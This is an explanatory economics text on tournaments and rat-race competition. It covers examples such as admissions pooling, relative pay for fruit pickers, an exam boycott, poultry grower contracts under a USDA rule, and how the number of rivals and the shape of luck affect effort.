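People can impose the same kind of loss on each other without competing for fixed prizes. *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (Akerlof, 1976) describes how this happens when employers judge ability by how hard people work. *The Rat Race Revisited* (Van Boxtel, 2023) applies the idea to consulting, investment banking and law. It summarizes Akerlof's model as one in which firms screen workers through a burdensome task.

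Suppose half of a firm's workers each produce $120 a day and the other half $80, and the firm pays everyone $100 a day because it can't tell them apart. For simplicity, assume extra hours produce nothing. An able worker would need $5 to make up for the fatigue and lost leisure of an extra hour, and a less able one would need $15.

Another firm now offers $120 for a day that is three hours longer. The able workers accept, because they are left with $105 after the cost of the extra hours. The less able would be left with only $75, so they stay. But their employer now knows that everyone who stayed produces $80, and cuts their pay to that. Each able worker has gained $5 and each less able worker has lost $20. The $15 difference is the cost to each able worker of the three extra hours, which produced nothing.

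Long hours usually produce something, and knowing who is able may help a firm put people in the right jobs. The hours are excessive only if their drawbacks outweigh these benefits. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996) argue in *Rat Race Redux* that they do in large American law firms. Partners in these firms share the income, so each wants the others to work hard. They therefore prefer to promote associates (junior lawyers) who are inclined to work very hard, which they judge partly by the hours associates bill to clients. In the model, firms offer different combinations of hours and pay, and lawyers who find long hours equally tiring end up in the same firm. Associates in every firm work more than the efficient number of hours.

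Landers and colleagues found support for this in data they collected from two large law firms. Two firms are limited evidence about a whole profession, and long hours have other possible explanations. *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* proposes that heavy workloads help firms learn sooner which associates would make good partners. The "up-or-out" rule, which requires associates to leave if they are not promoted, has the same purpose in this account. If so, limiting hours would let associates rest but also delay finding the best ones. Both theories predict long hours, so observing long hours doesn't show which theory is right.

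### Competing for a university place

University entrance exams are probably the clearest large-scale case of effort that mostly changes who gets which place. In countries such as China, Turkey and Brazil, a central exam largely decides who goes to which university. A student who hires a tutor may move up the ranking, but the number of places at each university stays the same, so someone else moves down. She may also learn something useful, though practising test-taking strategies is unlikely to teach her much that she will need later.

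*Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2016) examines whether students could be better off if universities knew less about their results. Olszewski and Siegel developed it with three further co-authors into a much larger study (Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2026. They model admission as an all-pay contest with very many contestants and prizes. Luck plays no part in the exam, everyone agrees which universities are better, and abler students need less effort to reach a given score.

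A simple case shows how much such a contest can waste. Suppose the values of the places are spread evenly from 0 to 100, students' abilities are spread evenly from zero upwards, and the effort needed for a given score is inversely proportional to ability. In equilibrium, preparing for the exam uses up half the value of each student's place. A student who ranks above 60% of the others gets a place worth 60, for a net gain of 30. The best student gets a place worth 100, for a net gain of 50.

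If the universities drew lots instead, nobody would need to prepare, and each student would get a place worth 50 on average. Almost every student would be better off, and the very best student would be exactly as well off as before. She would usually get a worse place, but not having to prepare would make up for it.

With other distributions of ability, a lottery for everyone may hurt the best students. Krishna and colleagues consider "pooling", which gives the same score to everyone within a range of ranks and assigns those students at random to the corresponding places. The student at the top of the range has the most to lose, because she gives up the best place in the group for an average one. They prove that pooling a single range benefits everyone if and only if it benefits her. She gains if many others in the range are nearly as able as she is, because staying ahead of them takes a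 lot of effort. If she is far ahead of them, she can get the best place with little effort and would rather keep the exam as it is.

One study used Turkish admissions data to estimate students' abilities and the value of the places. Pooling about the lowest 63% of scores raised applicants' estimated utility by about 32% and left none of them worse off. Of the policies that pool only the bottom of the ranking, this one gave applicants the highest total utility. Pooling about the lowest 52% would be safer because, given the estimated abilities, it would harm no applicant whatever the places were worth.

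These figures come from a simulation, and no country has tried the policy on real applicants. Krishna and colleagues tested it in a laboratory experiment based on the Turkish estimates, and most subjects behaved roughly as the model predicts. The exceptions were subjects just above the pooled range, who slightly reduced their own earnings, possibly because they liked the idea of a random draw.

The calculation also includes only the applicants' welfare, measured before the draw. A student near the top of the pool may welcome the policy beforehand but be furious after drawing one of the worst places. Students would also be less sorted by ability across universities, which could matter a good deal if able students gain more from good teaching. If preparation teaches useful skills, the country would lose some of those skills as well.

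Still, pooling reduces the incentive to prepare, which is more promising than trying to ban preparation. Krishna and colleagues mention that when South Korea ordered its cram schools to close by 10 p.m., some moved into residential buildings or blacked out their windows.

### Fruit pickers who held back

All these models assume that contestants ignore what their effort does to others. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, tested this assumption with records from a British fruit farm. According to Chicago Booth's *Working with Pay Pals*, for the first half of the 108-day season in summer 2002, a worker's pay depended on the ratio of her productivity to the average of everyone in the field that day. The farm then switched to a piece rate. The researchers measured productivity as kilograms of fruit picked per hour.

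The first scheme was not a rank-order tournament, because the size of a worker's lead mattered, but it created the same externality. Suppose 40 equally fast workers are in a field, pay is proportional to a worker's output relative to the field average, and one of them picks 10% more. The average rises by 0.25%, so her pay goes up by about 9.7% and everyone else's goes down by about 0.25%. Together, the others lose as much as she gains. If all 40 pick 10% more, nobody's pay changes.

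Bandiera and colleagues found that the average worker was at least 50% more productive under the piece rate. Such a large difference suggests that workers had been holding back under the relative scheme. Their common interest was to pick as little as the farm would tolerate, but they picked more than that, so they took the externality into account only in part.

A before-and-after comparison is open to other explanations, since the whole farm changed schemes at once and the workers were also gaining experience. Better evidence comes from how workers behaved around friends. Under relative pay, they held back more when friends worked alongside them. Under the piece rate, when picking faster didn't lower their friends' pay, working alongside friends had no effect on productivity. More experience or riper fruit would not easily produce that pattern.

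Workers did not slow down for their friends when they picked fruit from tall, dense plants that hid them from their neighbours. The slowdown on other fruit therefore looks more like an understanding among workers, which lasted as long as each could check that the others were keeping to it, than simple concern for friends' pay. Workers with that concern would have held back whether or not their friends were watching.

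This was a reason for the farm to prefer the piece rate. Students graded on a curve often know each other well, which should make it easier for them to agree to work less, but most of them study where the others cannot see, which should make such an agreement harder to enforce.

### The exam that nobody sat

Peter Fröhlich, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, graded his exams relative to the best score in the class. If the top student got 36 points out of 40, that counted as 100%, and everyone else's score was calculated as a percentage of 36. In December 2012 the students in three of his programming courses noticed that if nobody took the final exam, the highest score would be zero and everyone would have it. According to the *Inside Higher Ed* report quoted in *Prisoner's dilemma, exam grading, and social media* (2013), Fröhlich sat in the exam room while the students stood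 outside, and after 20 or 30 minutes he gave up and everyone left. He honoured his rule and gave them all an A.

According to The Aperiodical's *Applied game theory*, the *New York Times* blog Economix pointed out that the rule allowed at least two equilibria, one in which everyone takes the exam and one in which nobody does. Andrew Kelly, one of the organizers, explained why no one had a reason to break the boycott: "Handing out 0's to your classmates will not improve your performance". A student who took the exam alone would get 100%, but she would get the same score by staying in the boycott.

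The boycott was still fragile, because a single student could ruin it for everyone else by taking the exam. Take a student who would normally get 70% of the top score. If she stays away, she gets 100% if everyone else does too, and zero if anyone goes in. If she takes the exam, she gets 100% if she is alone and 70% if she is not. Apart from the time and effort involved, taking the exam is never the worse choice, and it is much better if she has any serious doubt that the others will stay away.

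The students dealt with this by watching each other. They tracked who had agreed in an online spreadsheet, and on the day they waited outside the exam rooms, ready to go in if anyone else did. That removed the danger of being left with a zero. It also meant that if one student went in, the whole class would follow, and she would get her usual 70% instead of 100%. Michael Webster, commenting on the blog post, guessed that the organizers had started with the two or three strongest students, since the others would then only have to watch those few. Nothing in the report confirms this, but it would have been sensible.

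Fröhlich's rule was unusually easy to exploit because it put no limit on the number of A grades. Under a curve with fixed shares, the students could not all have gained. If ten students skip the exam and the teacher has two A grades to give, she might draw lots, which would give each student a 20% chance of an A. The two best students would almost certainly get an A by taking the exam, so they would have good reason to take it.

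After the boycott, Fröhlich added a rule that everybody gets 0% if everybody scores zero. He also reserved the right to give everyone 0% if he thinks students are gaming the system again. He may need that right, because under the first rule alone, a class could still earn 100% each by agreeing to answer only a single one-point question. But any student who secretly answered a second one would halve all her classmates' marks, and they could not catch her by watching the door, as they could during the boycott.

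## When is it better to reward rank than output?

If workers care only about their average pay, a piece rate draws the same effort as a tournament, and under a piece rate one worker's effort doesn't lower her colleagues' pay. An employer therefore needs another reason to rank her staff. Lazear and Rosen suggested that ranking workers can be cheaper than measuring their output, and that comparing them cancels out luck that affects them all. In 1984 the economist James Malcomson added that an employer can cheat on a piece rate more easily than on a prize.

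### When output is hard to measure or to prove

An employer can award a prize knowing only who produced more, but to pay a piece rate she has to know how much each person produced. A teacher can often tell which of two essays is better without knowing how many marks separate them. Lazear and Rosen thought this explained why salesmen, whose sales are easy to count, usually earn a piece rate while executives compete for promotion. A chief executive's output is her effect on the whole company's profits, and the company can't afford to try every candidate in the job, so it judges them on their work in lower posts, which mostly shows who is better than whom.

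Ranking people is easy only when they do similar work. Comparing a head of sales with a head of research may well be harder than setting each a target.

Malcomson's argument applies when an employer can judge performance but nobody else can check her judgement. Suppose a manager promises each of her two assistants a bonus that rises with the quality of their work. She can save money by telling both of them that they did badly, and neither can prove otherwise. Assistants who foresee this won't work for the bonus. If she instead promises $100 to the better assistant and $60 to the other, she owes $160 however she rates them, so she saves nothing by understating their performance, and a court can check that she paid. She could still give the $100 to the assistant she likes more, because fixed prizes commit her only to the total.

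### Luck that hits everyone

Output is effort plus noise plus a common shock, so a worker's own output reflects her effort with an error whose variance is

Var(ε) + Var(η)

If the employer compares her with one rival, the common shock cancels out, but the rival's noise comes in. The variance becomes

2 Var(ε)

The comparison is therefore less noisy only if the common shock varies more than each worker's individual noise. Lazear and Rosen point out that the common shock can also be measurement error, such as when a supervisor marks everyone harshly or a counting machine runs fast for everyone.

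The table gives the variance of this error when the noise has a standard deviation of ten exam points (a variance of 100).

| What the employer looks at | No common shock | Common shock with variance 50 | Common shock with variance 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own output, alone or against a fixed standard | 100 | 150 | 500 |
| Own output minus one rival's | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Own output minus the average of nine peers | 111 | 111 | 111 |
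| Own output minus the best fraction of one rival's | 100 | 133 | 180 |
| Own output minus the best fraction of nine peers' average | 100 | 109 | 111 |

Rewarding rank can help when a common shock, such as a bad year for the whole firm, affects every worker's output. An employer who sees a worker miss a fixed standard can't tell whether she slacked or the shock lowered her output. If there is no common shock, a fixed standard is a better yardstick than a rival, because the rival's output depends partly on luck.

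The last two rows illustrate Bengt Holmström's 1982 finding that peers' results are worth using only for the information they carry about the common shock. Without a common shock, the best fraction to subtract is zero. With a common shock of variance 50, it is a third of the rival's output when there is one rival, and about four-fifths of the peers' average when there are nine. Green and Stokey report Holmström's further finding that, if luck is normally distributed, the group's average contains all the useful information about the shock. The best scheme then pays each worker according to her own output and the average. A tournament loses some of that information because rank doesn't show the size of the gaps between workers' outputs.

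Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that comparison also helps when a common shock multiplies what effort produces. Suppose good weather doubles what a fruit picker can gather in an hour. With a quota set for ordinary weather, she can finish early and stop. In a contest, her rivals are also picking twice as fast, and each extra hour she works puts her further ahead than it would in ordinary weather. She therefore has the most reason to work when her work is most productive. A piece rate also does this, but it makes her income depend on the weather.

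### The risk in the prize itself

A tournament removes the common shock from pay, but pay is still risky because it depends on who wins. In the earlier example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the efficient prizes were 2.77 and −0.77. Each is 1.77 away from the average, so the variance of pay is 3.14. Under the piece rate that produces the same effort, the variance of pay is 1 plus the variance of the common shock. The tournament is therefore less risky only if the common shock has a variance above 2.14, more than twice that of the noise.

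Workers who dislike risk will want weaker incentives under either scheme. Lazear and Rosen allowed for risk aversion in a table that compares the best tournament with the best piece rate when there is no common shock. The worker's utility is half the square root of her income, so she minds a given gamble less the richer she is. In the table, a worker with an outside income of 100 prefers the contest up to a noise variance of about 3, while a worker with 25 prefers it only below about 0.2. Lazear and Rosen attributed the contest's appeal to its two fixed prizes, which rule out the extreme incomes that a piece rate allows. They inferred that richer workers may choose contests and poorer ones piece rates.

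The published figures for the piece rate seem to be slightly too low, and the error is large enough to change the result.

| Outside income | Variance of noise | Contest | Piece rate, as published | Piece rate, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 5.012465 | 5.012155 | 5.012478 |
| 100 | 1 | 5.012295 | 5.012100 | 5.012423 |
| 100 | 3 | 5.011925 | 5.011940 | 5.012301 |
| 25 | 0.1 | 2.524725 | 2.524665 | 2.524828 |
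| 25 | 0.2 | 2.524575 | 2.524616 | 2.524780 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.523437 | 2.524237 | 2.524400 |

With an outside income of 100 and no luck, a piece rate would give the worker a utility of 0.5 × √100.5, or 5.012484. A noise variance of 0.1 should lower this by only 0.000006, but the published figure is lower by 0.00033. Cutting off the normal distribution four standard deviations either side of the mean would produce an error of about that size. Once the tails are included, the piece rate is better in every row of the original table, as the variances of pay would suggest. Lazear and Rosen also found that, with normal noise and the same kind of effort cost, the piece rate is always better if a worker's dislike of a gamble doesn't depend on her wealth. So their examples give no good reason to think risk-averse workers would choose a tournament when there is no common shock.

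### What Green and Stokey proved

Green and Stokey gave a more general answer. In their model, a risk-neutral employer hires identical workers who dislike risk. Each worker's utility is the utility of her income minus her effort, and a shock common to all workers is added to her output. Workers may get hints about the shock before choosing their effort, but the employer sees only each worker's output. The employer must offer every worker a minimum expected utility, so the better scheme is the one that leaves the employer more profit. They compare the tournament with any contract that depends only on a worker's own output, including piece rates, quotas and more complicated formulas.

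They first show that without a common shock, the best individual contract beats the best tournament, however many contestants there are. The proof turns a tournament into a better contract. With the earlier prizes of 2.77 and −0.77, a worker whose output is one standard deviation above average beats her rival 84% of the time, so her output earns her a gamble worth 2.21 on average. The employer could instead pay her a fixed sum for that output that she likes exactly as much as the gamble. Because she dislikes risk, the sum can be a little below 2.21. If the employer does this for every level of output, the worker has the same reason to make an effort, and the employer saves money.

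The second result is that the best tournament beats every individual contract, even with only two contestants, if the common shock is spread widely enough. As the shock grows, a worker's output depends less and less on her effort. Green and Stokey assume that there is a limit to how much utility money can provide, so the employer can't make up for this with ever larger differences in pay. Eventually the best individual contract is a flat wage, under which nobody makes an effort. The tournament works as well as before, because the shock doesn't affect anyone's rank.

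The third result is that, for any given common shock, a tournament with enough contestants beats the best individual contract. As the group grows, the employer's profit approaches what she could earn if she observed the shock directly, because rank becomes almost as informative as output with the shock removed. A worker whose noise puts her one standard deviation above the mean will on average outperform 84% of her rivals. With 100 rivals, the actual share typically differs from that by about 3.7 percentage points, and with 10,000 by less than 0.4. An employer who offers enough different prizes can therefore pay workers almost exactly what she would pay them for output if there were no common shocks.

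She can also set the same prizes whether she expects the common shock to be large or small. Green and Stokey think rankings are so common partly for this reason and partly because ranking may be easier than measuring output. The main weakness of their results as a guide to real workplaces is the assumption that all workers are identical. In a real group, rank also reflects differences in ability, which comparing workers doesn't remove. Green and Stokey also warn that the results could change in either direction if a worker's income affected how much she minds making an effort.

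### Contract chicken farming

American chicken farming resembles the model in that many farmers do the same work for the same company at the same time. According to the US Department of Agriculture's rule *Poultry Grower Payment Systems and Capital Improvement Systems* (2025), farmers under contract raise about 96% of broilers, the chickens that people eat. The company owns the birds and supplies chicks, feed and veterinary care, while the farmer, or grower, provides the housing, labour and utilities. When the birds are ready for slaughter, the company collects and weighs them.

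The company then compares growers who delivered in the same period, usually a week. Each earns a base rate per pound, adjusted by how her birds' feed use per pound of weight compares with the group's average. Suppose the base rate is 7 cents, and a grower gains or loses 1 cent for every 0.05 pounds of feed below or above the average. If the average is 1.80 pounds, a grower who used 1.75 earns 8 cents and one who used 1.85 earns 6. The industry calls this a tournament, although pay depends on how far a grower is from the average as well as on her rank.

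If a heatwave raises everyone's feed use by 0.1 pounds, nobody's pay rate changes. USDA notes that growers still lose if the heat leaves them with lighter flocks, because the company pays by the pound. But it also cites 1995 research by the economists Charles Knoeber and Walter Thurman, who found that tournaments move most production risk from growers to companies, compared with a fixed payment system.

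The scheme also has the property that Malcomson described. The company sets the group's total pay per pound in advance, so it would gain nothing by exaggerating how much feed everyone used, though it can still affect which growers get the money.

*Testing the Theory of Tournaments* (Knoeber and Thurman, 1994) compared growers' performance under tournaments and under pay schemes that took account of margins. The evidence was consistent with all three predictions it tested. First, changing all the prizes by the same amount did not affect performance. This supports the idea that effort depends on the spread of prizes and not their level, though failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding a predicted one. Second, in groups of mixed ability, the better growers chose less risky methods, which makes sense because a favourite has more to lose from luck. Third, companies tried to handicap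 growers of unequal ability or avoid mixing them.

### Unequal chicks

Many growers complain that the contest is unfair. Companies decide which chicks and feed each farm gets, how densely to stock it and when to collect the birds, all of which affect the result. USDA quotes a grower whose company compared twelve farms, but removed the three worst from the calculation and kept two with improbably good results. This raised the average, so farms near the middle earned less.

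A batch of weak chicks counts as noise in the theory, not as a common shock, because it hits only one farm, so comparing growers can't remove it. The grower who gets the weak chicks loses money, and the others gain because the average is worse. If chick quality varies a lot between farms while the weather varies little from week to week, paying growers by comparison can make their pay riskier than a fixed standard would.

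The company that sets the prizes also controls the noise, which isn't true in any of the models. The National Chicken Council, which represents the companies, tells farmers that they all receive the same feed and chicks of the same quality. Farmers can't easily check this, because only the company knows how it distributed the chicks and feed.

In Lazear and Rosen's model, employers offer good terms because workers can leave. Chicken growers often can't leave, because they borrow heavily to build houses that are useful for little else, and many have only one or two companies near enough to work for. In a survey cited by USDA, half of the growers with two companies in their area said they could not switch to the other. Some growers still defend the tournament, and told USDA that it rewards effort and that regulating it would take money from the best farmers.

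### The 2025 payment rule

In January 2025 the department issued a rule that would keep tournaments but restrict them. Companies could no longer cut a grower's rate for doing worse than other growers. The department would presume that a company was breaking the law if pay based on comparison exceeded 25% of all its payments to growers at a local operation over a year, though the company could argue otherwise. Companies would also have to compare growers fairly and disclose more when asking growers to invest in their farms.

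Banning deductions doesn't necessarily weaken incentives. In the example above, the company could lower its base rate from 7 cents to 6 and pay bonuses of up to 2 cents, and every grower would earn the same as before. The department foresaw this, and the rule requires companies to submit their contracts for review if average pay at an operation falls during the first three years.

The 25% limit would not change much either. USDA's *FAQs for Poultry Grower Payments Systems and Capital Improvement Systems* cites a review of a sample of companies, which suggests that comparison accounts for no more than 26% of pay at most operations. The rule explicitly allows bonuses, so the industry newsletter NCC Washington Report was wrong to claim in *USDA officially delays poultry payment rule* (2026) that it would have "effectively banned performance-based bonuses" and made companies pay all growers the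 same rate.

The duty of fair comparison deals with unequal chicks, but it does not require identical inputs for every flock. USDA explains that a company may compare growers over up to about a year, and that distributing inputs at random will usually be fair enough over that time. If a grower raises five flocks and the quality of her chicks varies independently from one to the next, averaging her results cuts the variance due to chick quality to a fifth. A grower who receives diseased chicks would leave the comparison for that flock, and the company could pay her the average rate of her previous five flocks. These measures are sensible because they reduce the noise while still protecting growers from common shocks.

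The rule's overall effect on effort is less clear. The department said in a Federal Register notice (2026) that existing research does not show how growers' incentives would change if deductions ended and pay varied less. The theory suggests that the effect would be small wherever companies kept the same pay differences between growers. A consent decree, a settlement approved by a court, already holds one poultry company to similar limits on deductions and performance pay, so comparing its growers with others might provide some evidence.

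The rule has not taken effect. It was due to do so on 1 July 2026, but a month earlier the department postponed it to 31 December 2027, citing high estimated costs, unresolved legal questions and encouragement from Congress. According to the Federal Register notice, the department received more than 2,800 comments on the proposed delay. About 2,700 opposed it, although some 2,600 of those were form letters.

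In July 2026 the department announced that it intends to rescind the rule, as RFD-TV's *Farm Groups Push Back on USDA Plan to Rescind Poultry Grower Rules* (2026) reported. The two largest general farm organizations, the American Farm Bureau Federation and the National Farmers Union, objected, while the National Chicken Council approved. According to Wicks, in *Three Biden-era competition rules marked for rescission under Trump Administration's regulatory agenda*, the agenda left open whether the government would withdraw the rule or delay it again. Rescinding the rule requires a new rulemaking, and until that is complete, the rule is still due to take effect at the end of 2027.

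## How does the number of rivals change effort when there is one prize?

Green and Stokey's large tournaments work well because the employer can offer many different prizes, but a firm choosing its next president has only one. This contest is winner-take-all, meaning the whole prize budget goes to first place. Effort depends on how much a little more work improves a candidate's chance of winning, and that improvement can shrink, stay the same or even grow as the field grows. Extra rivals therefore don't necessarily discourage effort, even though they reduce each equal candidate's chance of winning from one in two with two candidates to one in ten with ten.

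Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, show that when contestants are identical, how the number of rivals changes effort depends on how luck is distributed.

### A tie with the luckiest rival

In a symmetric equilibrium everyone makes the same effort, so a contestant wins if she is luckier than the luckiest of her n − 1 rivals. A little more effort changes the result only when her luck and that rival's are almost equal.

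A single rival draws x or less with probability F(x), so all n − 1 rivals do with probability F(x)ⁿ⁻¹. The density of the best draw among them is therefore (n − 1)F(x)ⁿ⁻² f(x). The contestant's own luck has density f(x) at the same point. Multiplying the two and adding up over every possible x gives the density of a tie:

bₙ = (n − 1) ∫ F(x)ⁿ⁻² f(x)² dx

If winning is worth 1 more than losing, this is also the gain from one more unit of effort, and each contestant works until

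C′(e) = bₙ

With two contestants, b₂ is the tie density g(0), and the condition matches Lazear and Rosen's. For a larger prize, bₙ is multiplied by the prize spread.

The more rivals a contestant has, the luckier the luckiest of them is likely to be. The effect on her effort depends on how likely she is to be that lucky herself.

### From flat luck to skewed luck

If noise is uniform, a contestant is equally likely to draw any amount of luck in the range. The gain from extra effort therefore doesn't depend on where the luckiest rival's draw falls, and effort is the same for any number of contestants. In Bull and colleagues' experiment, which used uniform noise, one more unit of effort added about 1.25 percentage points to a student's chance of beating one rival. It would add the same amount against nine rivals, raising her chance of winning from 10% to about 11.25%.

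Exponential noise, with density e⁻ˣ for x above zero, makes small amounts of good luck common and large amounts rare. At every level, its density equals the chance of exceeding that level. The average density at the luckiest rival's draw, bₙ, therefore equals the chance of beating that rival, which is 1/n when everyone makes the same effort. With ten contestants, each has a fifth of the incentive they would have with two.

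For standard normal noise, bₙ is 0.282 with two or three contestants, 0.257 with four, 0.154 with ten and 0.025 with a hundred. The third contestant makes no difference because the normal curve is symmetric. Adding one makes the luckiest rival's draw more likely to fall in the upper half of the curve and less likely to fall in the lower half, but the contestant's own density is the same in both halves. As the number of contestants rises beyond three, the luckiest rival's draw is more often in the thin upper tail, where the contestant's own draw is unlikely to match it.

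In the earlier exam example, where luck had a standard deviation of ten points, enough extra effort to add one point to a student's score raised her chance of beating one rival by nearly three percentage points. If she competes with nine others for a single prize, the same effort raises her chance of winning from 10% to about 11.5%, and with 99 others, from 1% to about 1.25%. With more rivals, the gain is larger relative to her initial chance but smaller in percentage points, and the gain in percentage points is what matters when she decides whether the extra revision is worth it.

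More rivals can also make everyone work harder. Suppose luck ranges from 0 to 10 and its density rises in a straight line, so the best draws are the most common (similar to the skewed luck in Song and Houser's experiment). Then bₙ is 0.133 with two contestants, 0.160 with three and 0.189 with ten. The luckiest rival will probably draw close to the maximum, but so will the contestant, and a little effort often decides which of them wins.

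In other cases effort first rises and then falls. In Ryvkin and Drugov's example, noise follows a lopsided version of the logistic curve, with a long tail of bad luck. At one setting of the curve's shape, each contestant has 20% more incentive in a field of four than in a field of two, but 10% less in a field of ten. They also prove that if the density of noise has a single peak, effort can't fall and then rise again as the number of contestants grows.

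### How much effort do they make together?

An employer may care more about total effort than about how hard each person works. If each person in a contest of ten works half as hard as each would in a contest of two, total effort is still two and a half times as high.

The table gives each contestant's effort, followed by the total, when effort e costs e²/2 and the prize is worth 1. Uniform noise covers a range of 10, normal noise has a standard deviation of 1, and exponential noise has a mean of 1. The last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution with density 1/(1 + x)² for x above zero, which makes extreme luck much more common than under a normal curve. The amount of luck differs between columns, so efforts are best compared down each column.

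| Contestants | Uniform | Normal | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 / 0.20 | 0.282 / 0.56 | 0.500 / 1.00 | 0.333 / 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.100 / 0.30 | 0.282 / 0.85 | 0.333 / 1.00 | 0.167 / 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.100 / 0.40 | 0.257 / 1.03 | 0.250 / 1.00 | 0.100 / 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.100 / 1.00 | 0.154 / 1.54 | 0.100 / 1.00 | 0.018 / 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.100 / 10.00 | 0.025 / 2.51 | 0.010 / 1.00 | 0.0002 / 0.02 |

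As the number of contestants grows, their total effort rises if the noise in performance is uniform or normal, stays constant if it is exponential, and falls if it is heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed noise, a hundred contestants together exert about 3% as much effort as two would.

The uniform column can't continue indefinitely. Each contestant's effort costs 0.005, and with 200 contestants her one-in-200 chance of the prize would also be worth 0.005, so she would gain nothing by competing. The equilibrium fails before that point. Ryvkin and Drugov's condition guarantees it for up to 100 contestants in this example, and they note that an equilibrium generally requires more luck as the number of contestants grows.

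### Close finishes and the hazard rate

The columns differ because of the hazard rate, h = f/(1 − F), the density of noise at a level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. *Robust Tournaments* describes it as the density of luck just above a level, given that the luck is better than that level.

Take the second-best draw among all n contestants. The winner's luck lies somewhere above it, and the hazard rate at that point measures how often she is only just ahead. In those cases, slightly less effort would have lost her the prize. Each contestant has one chance in n of being the winner, so Ryvkin and Drugov can rewrite the gain from effort as

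bₙ = (1/n) × the average of h at the second-best draw

When the cost of effort e is e²/2, each contestant's effort equals bₙ. Total effort is n × bₙ, which equals the average hazard rate at the second-best draw.

When noise is standard normal, contests with more people have closer finishes. The average gap between the best and second-best draws is 1.13 standard deviations with two contestants, 0.54 with ten and 0.36 with a hundred. The gap shrinks because the second-best draw moves up as more people enter, and the hazard rate of the noise rises from 0.80 at the mean to 1.53 one standard deviation above it and 2.37 two above. A little more effort is therefore more likely to change who wins, and total effort rises.

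Exponential noise has a constant hazard rate. The winner's lead over the second-best draw exceeds 0.69 half the time, however good that second-best draw is, so adding contestants doesn't change how close the finish tends to be.

With the heavy-tailed noise in the table, the hazard rate is 1/(1 + x), which falls as luck improves. Half the time, the winner leads by more than 4 if the second-best draw is 3, and by more than 10 if it is 9. In a large field, someone is usually so lucky that the others could not have caught her with any plausible amount of extra work. Each contestant knows this beforehand, so she makes little effort.

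Some distributions have a hazard rate that rises and then falls, such as the log-normal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm is normally distributed. With such a distribution, total effort can rise as the first few rivals join and fall as more join.

These results also depend on how quickly the cost of effort rises. If it rises more steeply than e²/2, people cut their effort less when their incentive weakens, so adding contestants is more likely to raise total effort. With exponential noise and a cost of e³/3, for example, each person's effort is 1/√n and total effort is √n, so a hundred contestants together exert about seven times as much effort as two. If the cost rises less steeply than e²/2, total effort under exponential noise falls as contestants are added.

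### Should an organizer limit entry?

Heavy tails are common in activities that resemble tournaments. Ryvkin and Drugov mention the demand for books on Amazon, stock market movements and the value of inventions, where a few successes are worth more than many ordinary results. They suggest that restricting competition can be beneficial in such settings. In the heavy-tailed example above, an organizer gets the most total effort by admitting only two contestants.

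That advice makes sense if luck only distorts the measurement of performance, as when a manager misjudges her staff. But a company running an invention contest wants the best invention, and a lucky discovery is as useful to it as one that took years of work. In the same heavy-tailed example, going from two contestants to ten lowers each one's effort from 0.333 to 0.018 but raises the median of the best draw from 2.4 to 13.9. The loss of effort is small compared with that gain, so the company should let more people in.

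The choice of how many contestants to admit is closer when extreme luck is rare. Ryvkin and Drugov study a contest with noise from the Gumbel distribution, the lopsided bell curve that links tournaments to lottery contests. The expected best performance, effort and luck combined, is 1.17 with two contestants and 1.23 with three. It then falls to 1.21 with six, because effort drops faster than the best luck among the contestants improves. It takes ten contestants to do better than three, so an organizer who wants the best top performance would have little reason to admit a fourth unless she could attract at least ten in total.

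### The lottery contest

In a lottery contest, where each unit of effort works like a raffle ticket, more rivals always reduce individual effort. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each ticket costs as much as it adds to effort, and everyone else chooses e*. A contestant who chooses e wins with probability e/(e + (n − 1)e*). Setting the gain from one more unit equal to its cost of 1, and then setting e equal to e*, gives

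e* = (n − 1)/n²

Each contestant therefore spends 0.25 when there are two, 0.222 when there are three and 0.09 when there are ten. Total spending is (n − 1)/n, which rises from half the value of the prize with two contestants to 90% with ten and 99% with a hundred. If the effort produces nothing useful, contestants in a large lottery contest waste effort worth nearly as much as the prize.

In *The shape of luck and competition in tournaments*, Ryvkin and Drugov (2019) explain why this is a special case of their model. The lottery is equivalent to a tournament in which luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing who comes first, and for a lottery the resulting noise has a Gumbel distribution. The change also affects costs, because raising effort by 1% costs more for someone who already works hard. The linear cost of buying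 tickets therefore acts like a cost of e²/2 in the tournament.

The Gumbel distribution's hazard rate rises but eventually levels off, and so does total effort as more contestants join. With normal noise, adding a third contestant doesn't change how hard each person works, and total effort keeps growing slowly however many people join. The Gumbel pattern is easy to mistake for a general law of competition because many laboratory experiments use lottery contests, which produce it.

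### When nobody knows how many rivals there are

Job applicants rarely know how many others have applied. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a public competition to improve the company's film recommendations, but many were inactive, so an active team could only guess how many others were still competing.

A contestant who doesn't know how many rivals she has can infer from taking part that her contest is more likely to be large than a contest picked at random. Suppose half of all contests have two contestants and half have ten. Ten of every twelve contestants are in a large contest, so her chance of being in one is five in six. Her effort depends on the average of b₂ and b₁₀, weighted by one-sixth and five-sixths. With normal noise and a cost of e²/2, her effort is 0.175.

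Contests of this kind average six contestants and a total effort of 1.05. If every contest had exactly six and everyone knew it, the total would be 1.27. Uncertainty lowers effort here because each extra contestant adds less to the total than the one before, so small contests lower the average more than large ones raise it. Earlier research, which used lottery contests, had always found that uncertainty about numbers reduces total effort. With the heavy-tailed noise from the table, uncertainty instead raises total effort, from 0.29 with exactly six contestants to 0.42.

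Contestants who might have no rivals have another reason to hold back, since they would win without trying if no one else entered. Suppose a contestant has nine possible rivals, each of whom independently enters with the same probability, and noise is normally distributed. If that probability is 10%, her effort is 0.171. At 30% it rises to 0.248, because she probably has some competition but not too much. If all nine are certain to enter, it falls to 0.154. So extra potential rivals can raise effort even where extra known rivals never do.

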